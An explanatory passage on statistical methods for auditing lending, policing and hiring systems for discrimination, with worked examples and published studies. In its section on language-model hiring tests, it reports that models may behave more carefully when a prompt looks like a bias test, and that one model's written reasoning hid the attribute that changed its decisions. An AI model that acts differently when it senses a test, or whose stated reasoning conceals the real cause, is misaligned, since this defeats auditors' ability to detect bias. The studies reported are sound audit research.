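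The threshold test avoids this problem by also assuming that race and department each shift the curves in a consistent way. With four races and 100 departments, the tester observes 800 rates and would have to estimate 1,200 unknown quantities without the assumption, but only 606 with it. The method needs at least three groups and five departments to have fewer unknowns than rates. The invented lender has only two groups, so even with hundreds of branches there would be two more unknowns than rates, and the tester's prior assumptions would have to make up the difference.

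Simoiu and colleagues analysed 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Driver's race | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimated cut-off for Asian drivers is close to that for white drivers, although the outcome test alone would suggest discrimination against Asian drivers. For Black drivers, search rates and success rates both pointed to discrimination in 57 departments and gave conflicting results in 42. The threshold test found lower cut-offs for Black drivers in nearly every department.

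In Raleigh, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test therefore suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test gives cut-offs of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests the opposite. Simoiu and colleagues think the tests may disagree because more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view. Stopped Black drivers were three times as likely as stopped white drivers to be searched because an officer had seen suspected contraband, and officers found contraband in 52% of such searches. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that it is hard to be sure which test is right.

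Their other checks are more reassuring. The law allows some searches on less than probable cause, so they repeated the analysis using only searches that required it. The cut-offs rose to 40% for white drivers and 38% for Asian drivers, but only to 8% for Black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the test correctly found little difference between days. They could not check whether officers suspected more serious offences when stopping Black or Hispanic drivers, which might justify a lower cut-off.

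The estimates also depend on how the tester sets up the model. In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) fitted the standard test separately to New York police stops made in daylight and after dark, using only times of day that are light in some parts of the year and dark in others. Officers see a pedestrian's race less easily in the dark, but the people on the street should carry contraband about as often. The standard test still produced very different risk curves for the same racial group in daylight and after dark. Yuan and Ye's version forces these curves to match and does not let a cut-off be higher after dark. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the cut-offs less accurately. Yuan and Ye built both assumptions into the simulated data, so the simulations do not test how well their version works when the assumptions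 are wrong.

### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel avoid estimating risk curves by combining two simple comparisons. Their robust outcome test concludes that a lender holds group b to a higher standard only if both of these conditions are true:

1. The lender approves group b less often: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b) < P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a).
2. Approved members of group b repay more often: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b) > P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a).

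The test relies on an assumption called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let q be an applicant's true probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows. Among applicants with the same q, the share who belong to group b must either never fall or never rise as q increases. Gaebler and Goel expect this to be roughly true when good and bad risks are equally hard to tell apart in both groups.

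The proof is by contradiction. If group b's cut-off were no higher than group a's, one of the conditions would have to fail.

- If group b's applicants are better risks overall, the assumption implies that at least as large a share of them clears any given cut-off. A lower cut-off for group b can only add to its approvals. Group b's approval rate is therefore at least as high as group a's, and condition 1 fails.
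- If group b's applicants are worse risks overall, the assumption implies that those above any given cut-off repay no more often than group a's. A lower cut-off for group b lets in weaker applicants and can only reduce its repayment rate. Condition 2 fails.

Both conditions can therefore be true only if group b faces a higher cut-off. When only one is true, the test is inconclusive. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the test to academic peer review, stresses that an inconclusive result is not evidence of equal cut-offs.

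The cut-off in this proof applies to q, the true probability, not to the lender's score. If a system requires a score of 0.70 from everyone but its scores for group b are 0.10 too low, members of group b need a true probability of 0.80. Gaebler and Goel count this as a double standard even if nobody intended it. The test cannot distinguish a deliberately higher cut-off from a faulty model.

The assumption can fail. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel, a bank again uses a 50% cut-off for everyone. It approves 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and of those approved, 62% and 67% repay. Both conditions wrongly point to discrimination against the group with fewer approvals. That group's repayment probabilities are more spread out, so it has more very bad risks, whom the bank refuses, and more very good ones, who raise its repayment rate.

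To see how often this happens in practice, Gaebler and Goel estimated risks in several real datasets. For lending, they trained a model on about 260,000 borrowers from an online platform and applied it to about 130,000 applicants. For recidivism, they converted the COMPAS scores of about 11,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, into probabilities of rearrest. In both cases, the shares of Black and Hispanic people rose or fell fairly steadily with risk, as they did in data on police searches and law school admissions. The lending result is weaker evidence than it appears because the model was trained only on people who had received loans, so the selective labels problem affects this check of the assumption too.

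They then simulated decisions with many pairs of cut-offs, using the same estimated risks. The robust test was nearly always right when its result was conclusive, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the cut-offs favoured. The robust test was inconclusive more often when the groups' base rates were far apart, because the group with the higher base rate then tends to have both more approvals and better repayment, even if the other group faces a moderately higher cut-off.

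Gaebler and Goel also applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The test indicates discrimination against a group when officers search its members more often but find contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people.

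Gaebler and Goel regard this last result as implausible because it conflicts with a large body of earlier research. That conflict is some reason to doubt the result, although several of the earlier studies used outcome tests themselves. Gaebler and Goel also could not check the monotone assumption in the Californian data, because officers recorded many details only when they made a search. Their evidence that the assumption is approximately true in California comes from similar data on police stops in New York.

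### Applying the robust test to the lender

The invented lender meets both conditions because it approves group b less often and group b's borrowers repay slightly more often. The test therefore suggests that the lender holds group b to a stricter standard.

The gap in approval rates is far too large to be luck, but the gap in repayment rates is not. Of the 1,050 borrowers, 954 repaid, so the pooled repayment rate is 0.909 and

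z = 0.02 / √[0.909 × 0.091 × (1/600 + 1/450)] = 0.02 / 0.0180 ≈ 1.1.

The combined result is only as strong as the weaker of the two comparisons. Gaebler and Goel suggest using the larger of the two one-tailed p-values, which is 0.13 here. If the rates stayed the same, the lender would need roughly 3,100 applicants per group for the repayment gap to reach a z of 1.96. A one-tailed test at the 5% level requires a z of 1.645, which would take about 2,200 applicants per group.

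A larger sample would not make the conclusion correct, however. If the lender's scores fall into the bands of the previous section, the lender uses one cut-off for everyone. Group b makes up 64%, 49%, 31% and 47% of applicants from the lowest band to the highest. The monotone assumption fails because this share falls and then rises. With 3,100 applicants per group, the test would give statistically significant evidence of a double standard that does not exist.

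A tester who has only the approval and repayment rates cannot detect this error, because a lender with a higher cut-off for group b could produce the same figures. Scores for all 2,000 applicants would reveal it, if the scores are accurate for both groups. The tester could then calculate group b's share in each band without knowing whether any refused applicant would have repaid. A tester who cannot get the scores should report that the result depends on the assumption.

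### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct way to learn how refused applicants would have behaved is to approve some of them at random. If the invented lender did this for a tenth of the people it would normally refuse, it would lend to 40 more people in group a and 55 more in group b. About 16 of those in group a and 19 in group b would repay. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 160 and 190 good borrowers among all those refused. The estimated true positive rates are then 77% and 69%, which match the real ones. A single experiment of this size would be imprecise, though, because chance could put the estimate for group a between about 71% and 84%.

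The experiment would also produce about 60 bad loans, which would cost the lender money and could damage the borrowers' credit records. Such experiments are easier to justify when the extra decision does little harm than when a court would have to release defendants whom a judge considers dangerous. A lender could limit the harm by offering small loans, but people who repay a small loan might not repay a large one.

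Testers can sometimes get similar information without an experiment if some decision makers are more lenient than others. Suppose the invented lender assigns applicants at random to two branches, and the second has a lower cut-off and also approves the low band. The tester can compare the branches to see how repayment changes as a branch approves more people, then extend the trend to a branch that approves everyone.

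| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Strict branch: approved | 60% | 45% |
| Strict branch: borrowers who repay | 90% | 92% |
| Lenient branch: approved | 80% | 64% |
| Lenient branch: borrowers who repay | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Straight-line estimate of repayment if all got loans | 75% | 64.5% |
| True repayment rate if all got loans | 70% | 60% |
| Estimated true positive rate, strict branch | 72% | 64% |
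| Actual true positive rate, strict branch | 77% | 69% |

The straight line overestimates repayment for both groups because repayment drops sharply in the very low band, where neither branch approves anyone. The estimated gap in true positive rates still matches the true gap of 8 points, but only because the two errors happen to cancel out. A branch that approved nearly everyone would leave far fewer outcomes to estimate.

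In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this method on bail decisions in New York City. Their data cover 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013, which courts assigned roughly at random to 268 judges. They built an algorithm that predicted, without using race, whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. They set its cut-off so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the share that the judges released.

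To compare white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way, they needed to know how the detained defendants would have behaved:

1. For each judge, they calculated the misconduct rate among released defendants of each race.
2. They fitted a curve through the judges' results and extended it to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. It implied that 34.6% of all white defendants and 43.6% of all Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.
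3. They used the same method to estimate the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. The results were 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants.

Dividing the shares in step 3 by those in step 2 shows that, among defendants who would commit misconduct, the algorithm recommended releasing about 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among defendants who would not, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The average gap between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct was 7.9 percentage points, or 76% of the raw 10.4-point gap in recommended release rates. An equal opportunity test limited to defendants who would not commit misconduct could have failed to detect this disparity.

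Arnold and colleagues also calculated the gap using released defendants alone. This estimate was only 1.2 points lower, so they conclude that selective labels caused little bias in this case. Testers can't assume the same elsewhere. New York's judges released almost three-quarters of defendants, so relatively few outcomes were missing. They also decided without this algorithm, so they released some people it would have detained. Using accepted people alone doesn't work when a lender's own software chooses the borrowers, because the repayment records then include nobody it refused.

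The method also works for scores. Using the New York data, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) found in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* that a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They suggest that testers could also use the approach for lending. It would suit a bank that randomly assigns applications to loan officers who differ in leniency. A lender whose software applies one cut-off to everyone has no such variation, so it would have to create some, for example by lowering the cut-off for a random sample of applicants.

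## Submitting matched and altered inputs

A tester with no repayment records can still find out whether a lender's software responds to group membership. The tester submits an application, changes one detail, submits it again and compares the outputs.

### From car dealerships to résumés

*Testing discrimination in practice* reports that the US housing department pioneered this method, the paired test, in the 1970s to examine how people treated minority home buyers and renters.

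For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman sent 38 testers to 153 dealerships around Chicago. At each dealership, two testers, one of them always a white man, bargained for the same model of car, usually within a few days of each other. The researchers chose testers of similar age, education and attractiveness, had them wear similar clothes, and trained them for two days to follow a script. The testers did not know that the study was about discrimination or that another tester would visit the same dealership.

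Dealers would have made an average profit of $564 on their final offers to white men, $657 on those to white women, $975 on those to Black women and $1,665 on those to Black men. The difference between white women and white men could have been due to chance. Dealers' opening offers to Black men were $935 higher than those to white men, and bargaining widened the gap because dealers then came down by $455 for white men but only $289 for Black men. Only five Black men took part, so one or two unusual negotiators could have affected the result despite the script.

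In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) avoided this problem by inventing applicants. They sent 4,870 résumés in reply to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Each employer usually received two stronger and two weaker résumés, and the researchers randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Applicants with white names received more callbacks for 111 adverts, and those with Black names received more for 46. Employers treated the two groups equally for the other 1,166 adverts, in most cases because they called nobody.

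An employer would probably notice two copies of the same résumé, so the résumés in this study had different contents, and the comparison relied on randomly assigning the names. Software usually processes each application separately, so a tester can submit the same application twice and change only the name.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Suppose a consumer organization writes 200 applications and submits each one to the hypothetical lender twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B.

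| Lender's decisions | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same decision for both versions | 176 |
| Approves only the group a version | 18 |
| Approves only the group b version | 6 |

The approval rate is 6 percentage points higher for the group a versions, since (18 − 6)/200 = 0.06. The exact form of McNemar's test shows whether this could be luck. It uses only the 24 pairs with different decisions. If the lender favoured neither group, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses is

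[C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ = 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.011

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of 24. A two-sided test also counts results that are equally lopsided in favour of group b, which doubles the p-value to about 0.02.

A tester who ignored the pairing could miss this gap. If the lender approved 100 of the group a versions and 88 of the group b versions, the z-test for selection rates would give z = 1.2 and a p-value of about 0.23. That test allows for chance differences in the strength of the two groups' applications, which pairing rules out.

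If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair with different decisions proves that the name mattered. The p-value is then evidence about whether the software generally favours group a in applications like these. If the outputs vary randomly, the tester should also submit exact copies of some applications to see how often the decision changes by chance.

### What a changed name represents

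A paired test can distinguish the two earlier lending policies that produced the same 15-point gap, one based on the applicant's district and the other on the applicant's group. Changing only the group would reveal the group-based policy but have no effect under the district-based one, because the district would stay the same. A paired test that finds no differences therefore doesn't rule out discrimination through proxies.

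Testers often cannot change the protected attribute because the form does not ask for it, so they change a signal of it, such as a name. The signal may be too weak or may also convey something else. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were much more common among babies of one race, Black or white, than the other, then asked people in Chicago to guess the race of someone with each name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but not recognised as such by many people. They also checked whether employers might be reacting to social class, and found little relationship between callback rates and the education of mothers who chose each name. Even so, their results apply to people with distinctive names, which many Black Americans do not have.

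Researchers must also decide which differences between testers to remove. Ayres and Siegelman gave their testers similar clothes but did not try to match their accents. *Testing discrimination in practice* defends this choice, arguing that accent is part of how people understand race. Removing every such difference probably makes a test underestimate discrimination, since real applicants do not all dress and speak alike.

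### Changing the features that depend on the attribute

Counterfactual fairness, a criterion from Kusner and colleagues, addresses this problem by also changing the features that depend on the attribute. It requires a causal model, which consists of a graph with an arrow from each feature to the features it affects, and an equation for each arrow.

In the earlier income example, 70% of group a and 40% of group b had high incomes. The lender approved 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners, whatever their group. Changing only the group on an application would therefore have no effect. Now suppose the tester's causal graph has an arrow from group to income. Its equation assumes that people would keep their income rank if their group changed, so that someone in the middle of group b would be in the middle of group a. The test then has three steps:

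1. Infer the applicant's rank from the recorded income. A low earner in group b must be in the bottom 60% of that group.
2. Change the group to a and keep the rank.
3. Recalculate the income and the decision. Only the bottom 30% of group a have low incomes, so half of group b's low earners would have had high incomes in group a. Their average chance of approval rises from 25% to 50%.

The lender fails the test, although it would pass one that changed only the group.

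The result depends on whether the graph has an arrow from group membership to income. Suppose group b's applicants earn less only because the lender advertises to younger people in that group. Group membership then has no effect on anyone's income, so the graph should have no arrow, and the lender passes the test. A table of applicants' groups and incomes would look the same with or without that effect, so the tester needs other evidence to choose between the graphs.

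The result also depends on the equation used for income. If changing someone's group meant drawing a new income at random from the other group, every member of group b would have a 60% chance of approval as a member of group a. High earners in group b, who currently have a 75% chance, would then do worse after the change. The two equations imply the same totals for each group, so a tester cannot tell from those totals which is right.

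A lender could object that income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan. To allow for this, path-specific versions of the test let the tester label some paths through the graph as fair and count only effects along the others. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out that these versions still treat race as a switch at the top of the graph.

### Can race change on its own?

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that it is a mistake to treat race as a trait that can be changed while everything else about a person stays the same. In her view, slavery, segregation and other practices created racial categories, and these categories affect what a person's other characteristics mean. Two people who differ on paper only in race are therefore not otherwise identical. Her objection does not depend on whether experimenters can change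 a person's race, since they can change the signs of it. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate her argument with an applicant named Jamal who studied at Howard University, a historically Black institution. If a tester changes his race to white but keeps his name and degree, the name and degree take on a different social meaning.

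Kohler-Hausmann concludes that causal tests cannot identify discrimination without a moral theory of fair treatment and an account of what racial categories mean in a society.

Mossé and colleagues describe several replies. Greiner and Rubin propose studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change by altering a name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in research on causal inference and note that researchers commonly equate this effect with disparate treatment. Sen and Wasow treat race as a bundle of components and look for the effect of any one of them. Weinberger focuses on the signals of race.

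Mossé and colleagues instead treat race as a higher-level description of more specific features, just as "red" is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird that pecks at anything red pecks at a crimson object, it does so both because the object is crimson and because it is red. Redness is still a cause even though nobody can make the object blue without changing its exact shade. Changing race likewise always means changing some of the features that make it up. Researchers must state which features those are, and others can then dispute the list.

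The objection limits what the results of a software test mean but does not invalidate them. If replacing one name with another changes the decision of a lender's software, then the name affects the decision, whichever theory of race is correct. The objection is stronger against the claims that a 6-point gap between names measures the whole effect of race, or that finding no gap rules out discrimination. Testers can avoid both claims by reporting exactly which features they changed and which they kept the same.

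### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks a rule about how the output should change when the input changes. For the lender, the rule could be that a higher income must never lower the score, whatever the applicant's group. If h is income, x is everything else on the form, and g and g′ are any two groups, the same or different, the rule is

R(h′, x, g′) ≥ R(h, x, g) whenever h′ > h.

Suppose an applicant from group a with an income of $40,000 gets a score of 0.71. The tester raises the income to $42,000 and submits the application once for each group. The score is 0.73 for group a but 0.69 for group b. The lender breaks the rule because the applicant from group b scores lower than an otherwise identical applicant from group a who earns less.

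The tester would have missed this if they had raised incomes only within each group, because a lender that deducts 0.04 from every group b score still gives higher scores to higher earners in that group. A large increase in income could also hide the deduction, so small increases make the test more sensitive. If each extra $1,000 adds 0.01, an increase of $10,000 would raise the group b applicant's score to 0.77 and satisfy the rule.

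Testers can find a different fault by comparing inputs within a group. If the training data contained few high earners from group b, the software might have learned to lower their scores as their income rises.

The rule must suit the product. A lender that offers subsidised loans to people on low incomes has good reason to give higher earners lower scores, so a breach of the rule would not indicate a fault.

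### Choosing which inputs to submit

Pairwise coverage reduces the number of applications a tester must submit by requiring only that every pair of values from two different features appear in at least one application. With three features of three values each, nine of the 27 possible applications are enough. In this table, each cell gives the district for one application.

| | No debts | Some debts | Heavy debts |
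|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | North | Centre | South |
| Middle income | Centre | South | North |
| High income | South | North | Centre |

In these nine applications, each income level appears once with each debt level and once with each district, and each debt level appears once with each district. Submitting every application for both groups takes 18 queries, compared with 54 for every combination. The tester must first divide continuous features such as income into ranges. The method can miss a fault that occurs only when three features have particular values. For example, these nine applications would not reveal that the lender mistreats members of group b who have low incomes, no debts and homes in the south.

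Random mutation can reach such cases by repeatedly making small random changes to an application. It works better when the tester uses earlier outputs to guide the search:

1. Submit a random application for both groups and record the difference in scores.
2. Change a few features slightly and submit both versions again.
3. If the difference has grown, continue from the new application. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
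4. Stop when the two versions get different decisions, or when the difference passes a chosen limit.

Suppose two applications differ only in the applicant's group, and the difference between their scores grows from 0.01 to 0.04 as the tester increases the debts on both. The tester can then adjust the income on both until the scores are 0.72 and 0.68. If the cut-off is 0.70, changing only the group now changes the decision.

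A tester who sees only decisions cannot use score differences to guide the search for bias. One solution is to train a substitute model on the system's recorded decisions, search the substitute for cases likely to reveal bias, and check those cases on the real system. This can take more queries than some operators allow.

The number of cases a search finds does not show how many real applicants the fault affects. Suppose a search finds 300 applications for which changing the applicant's group changes the decision. They may all be slight variations of one application, with a combination of income, debts and family size that no real applicant has. Dividing 300 by the number of queries does not give the share of real applicants affected either, because the result depends mostly on how efficient the search was.

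To estimate how often changing an applicant's group changes the decision, the tester must make that change in each of a random sample of real applications. If the decision changes in 30 out of 1,000, the estimated rate is 3%. The consumer group's paired test has the same limitation as the search. The decision changed in 12% of its pairs, but the consumer group wrote those applications itself, so the rate could be very different for the lender's actual applicants.

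### Paired tests of language models

Researchers have recently run many paired tests on language models, the text-generating software behind chatbots, because employers have begun to screen job applicants with these models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models real US job postings and pairs of invented applicants who differed only in name. Each model decided whether to call back the applicants in 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the later models also favoured women.

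Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. But they tested only one model from 2023, so their results cannot show whether others from that time also favoured white names.

The direction of bias can depend on what the tester asks the model to do. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model's average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions, whether they told it to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert.

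The researchers changed the names and pronouns in these versions and also added wording that people associate with men or women, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". In a smaller experiment that separated the two kinds of change, the male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing several signals at once makes an application more realistic but makes the cause of a gap harder to identify.

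The format of the task can also affect the results. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to assess requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when they ranked requests side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several people, the racial gap was $36 if the requests differed only in the names, and $121 if they also described different situations. Lukk suggests that models may behave more carefully when a prompt looks like a test for bias.

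In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried to reproduce the reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. For hiring, their data rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but they don't rule one out for lending or triage.

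Obvious tests also caused problems. When four applications differed only in names that signalled race, the models ranked them all equal. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not show that the models treat race specially. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the applications varied in quality. Being first on the list improved an applicant's rank by about as much as any difference between groups, so testers should vary the order.

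Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions had almost no effect when they compared the same applications. Black applicants' ratings had at first seemed to fall sharply under the new wording, but only because the Black and white names were attached to different applications.

Adding realistic details to a prompt can have a much larger effect than rewording it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found almost no racial or gender gaps when they gave models simple prompts with an instruction not to discriminate. Gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates, when they kept that instruction but added a company's name, location and culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. One model's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

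The details interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. With a description of Meta added, commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. For 63 résumés, changing the signal of race or gender changed one Anthropic model's decision, but its written reasoning never mentioned either attribute, so reading it did not reveal the bias.

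These results do not contradict those of Vohra and Ravikiran, who used newer models and short prompts without such details. But they mean that testing a language model on its own gives weak evidence about a hiring product built on it, because the product adds its own instructions and information about the employer. A tester should submit each matched application separately through the product itself, among ordinary applications, so that the model receives the same kind of prompt as for real applicants.

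## Comparing the system with another system or model

A tester can submit the same application to two systems and check whether they reach the same decision, whereas a paired test submits two versions of an application to one system.

### Rival systems and earlier versions

Differential testing compares a system with another that does the same job, such as a competitor's product. The tester needs each applicant's group and both systems' outputs for the same inputs, but doesn't need outcomes. Suppose a rival runs its own credit model on the invented lender's 2,000 applications.

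| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 580 | 430 |
| Only the lender approves | 20 | 20 |
| Only the rival approves | 30 | 120 |
| Both refuse | 370 | 430 |

The models make different decisions about 50 applicants in group a and 140 in group b, and 120 of the 140 are people whom only the rival would approve. The lender may be too strict with these people, or the rival too lenient. The rival may also charge more interest, which would let it accept riskier borrowers.

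Loan officers would have to examine the disputed cases to find out, but they could review these 190 files much faster than all 2,000. If the 120 applicants went on to borrow from the rival, their repayment records would be better evidence. If 96 of them (80%) repaid, their repayment rate would equal that of the lowest score band the lender approves.

Human experts can also replace the second system by deciding the same applications without seeing the software's answers. This costs more, so it is better suited to a sample of the applications than to all of them.

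Agreement between two systems is weak evidence that either is fair. Suppose the rival had trained its model on the same past loans as the lender, and the model had learned the same mistakes about group b. The rival would also refuse the 120, leaving 50 disagreements in group a and only 20 in group b, even though the lender would still be refusing 31% of group b's good borrowers. Separate training data reduces this risk but does not remove it, because different developers often make the same mistakes.

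Back-to-back testing compares a system with its own earlier version. The tester saves a set of loan applications with the old outputs, resubmits them after each update, and counts the changed decisions in each group. An outsider with query access can do this too. If an update turns 5 approvals into refusals in group A and 40 in group B, the lender has a specific change to explain. If no decisions change, any bias in the old version remains in the new one.

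### Two variants on comparable applicants

In A/B testing, a company randomly assigns each user to one of two variants of a system. The tester needs to know each user's variant, group and result. Outsiders can rarely run such a test because they do not control the assignment.

Suppose the lender sends half of its applicants to a model retrained without postcodes. The existing model approves 60% of group a and 45% of group b, while the retrained model approves 58% and 52%. Removing postcodes appears to have cut the gap from 15 points to 6. But with about 500 applicants per group for each model, the 9-point change has a z-score of about 2.0, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

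The lender would get a more precise answer by running both variants on all 2,000 applications, because differences between applicants would then cancel out. A/B testing is worth the lost precision when the result depends on how people respond, such as whether they accept a loan offer or keep up their payments. Social networks also run A/B tests when they turn off ranking for some users.

### Distill-and-compare

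A tester without a second system can build one by training a model to imitate the first system's recorded outputs, a technique called distillation. The imitation is useful if people can read it. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) trains two readable models on the same records, one to predict the black box's scores and the other to predict the true outcomes. The method needs scores, outcomes and input features, but does not require querying the black box.

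Both models add up a separate contribution from each feature:

prediction = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

The tester can plot each h as a graph, and can add terms for pairs of features. For each value of a feature, the tester calculates s − o, the feature's contribution in the imitation minus its contribution in the outcome model, with a confidence interval. For a risk score, a positive difference means the black box seems to assign more risk to that value than the outcomes justify. Some scores do not rise linearly with the actual risk, so the tester rescales them before training.

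The tester includes protected attributes as inputs even if the black box never receives them, because the imitation model may then reveal the effect of proxies for those attributes. For a lender, the outcome model can learn only from people who got loans, which is known as the selective labels problem.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two police scores they already knew something about. One was a score for whether a person stopped in New York had a weapon, which gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for signs of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The imitation recovered these weights from 126,457 stops and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used eight of them. The imitation relied on those eight and not on the others,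 which included race and sex.

The method also found discrepancies between two commercial scores and actual outcomes. The imitation of COMPAS, a recidivism score, assigned more risk to Black defendants, and less to white defendants, than the outcomes justified. It also overstated risk for women and understated it for men. For the online lender Lending Club, the outcome model showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than in later years. The imitation showed much smaller effects, so Lending Club may have been slow to update its score.

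Some of these findings are more trustworthy than others, because some of the imitations were much closer to the original scores. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the best imitation of each score.

| Score | Scale | Typical error | Error as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York weapon score | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Chicago police | 0–500 | 14.0 | 3% |
| Lending Club | 2–36 | 2.5 | 7% |
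| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.0 | 22% |

Even flexible models that are hard to interpret did no better on COMPAS. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which suggests that the data lacked important inputs.

Tan and colleagues propose a test for this. If the black box uses a missing feature that also helps to predict outcomes, the imitation and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other scores. However, the test can miss a feature that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome. The irrelevant district used by the invented lender is such a feature, and a tester looking for bias would particularly want to find it.

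### Removing a feature and its traces

One way to measure a feature's influence is to scramble it and see how much the outputs change. This fails if the software uses a proxy instead. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing black-box models for indirect influence*, remove a feature together with what the other features reveal about it. To remove group membership, the tester takes these steps:

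1. For a numerical feature such as income, find each person's rank within their own group. Replace their income with the median of the groups' incomes at that rank. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
2. For a feature with categories, such as district, change as few entries as possible until each category has the same share of every group.
3. Submit the altered records and count how many outputs change, or measure how much accuracy falls.

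Counting changed outputs requires no ground truth. In the earlier example, 70% of group a and 40% of group b lived in the north, where the lender approved 75% of applicants, compared with 25% in the south. Step 2 makes both groups 55% northern by changing the recorded region of 150 people in each group. If half of these edits change the decision, 150 of the 2,000 decisions change and both groups' approval rates become 52.5%, whereas scrambling group membership alone would have changed no decisions.

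Adler and colleagues demonstrated the difference with artificial data in which one feature was exactly twice another, and a model that used only the original. A method that scrambled features measured no influence from the doubled one, but removing that feature with their procedure cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 53%, little better than guessing.

The procedure alters one feature at a time, so combinations of features may still reveal a person's group. *Disentangling Influence* describes a later method that uses learned representations of the data to identify proxies. Neither method can show whether a proxy is legitimate.

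### A European bank's credit limits

Adebayo and Kagal (2016), in *Iterative Orthogonal Feature Projection for Diagnosing Bias in Black-Box Models*, used a related method on credit limits that a major European bank had calculated for 400,000 customers. If g is the column of data for gender and x is another column, such as income, the method replaces x with

x − [(g · x) / (g · g)] g

where the dot means multiplying the two columns row by row and adding up the results. The new column has no linear relationship with g in this sense. Adebayo and Kagal also added transformed versions of each feature, such as logarithms, to capture relationships that are not straight lines. They then ranked features by how much predictions worsened when they removed each one.

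The credit limits depended little on gender under all three ranking methods. Adebayo's thesis on the same project, *FairML* (2016), reports that gender came last in a combined ranking, both for credit limits and for the bank's model of default risk.

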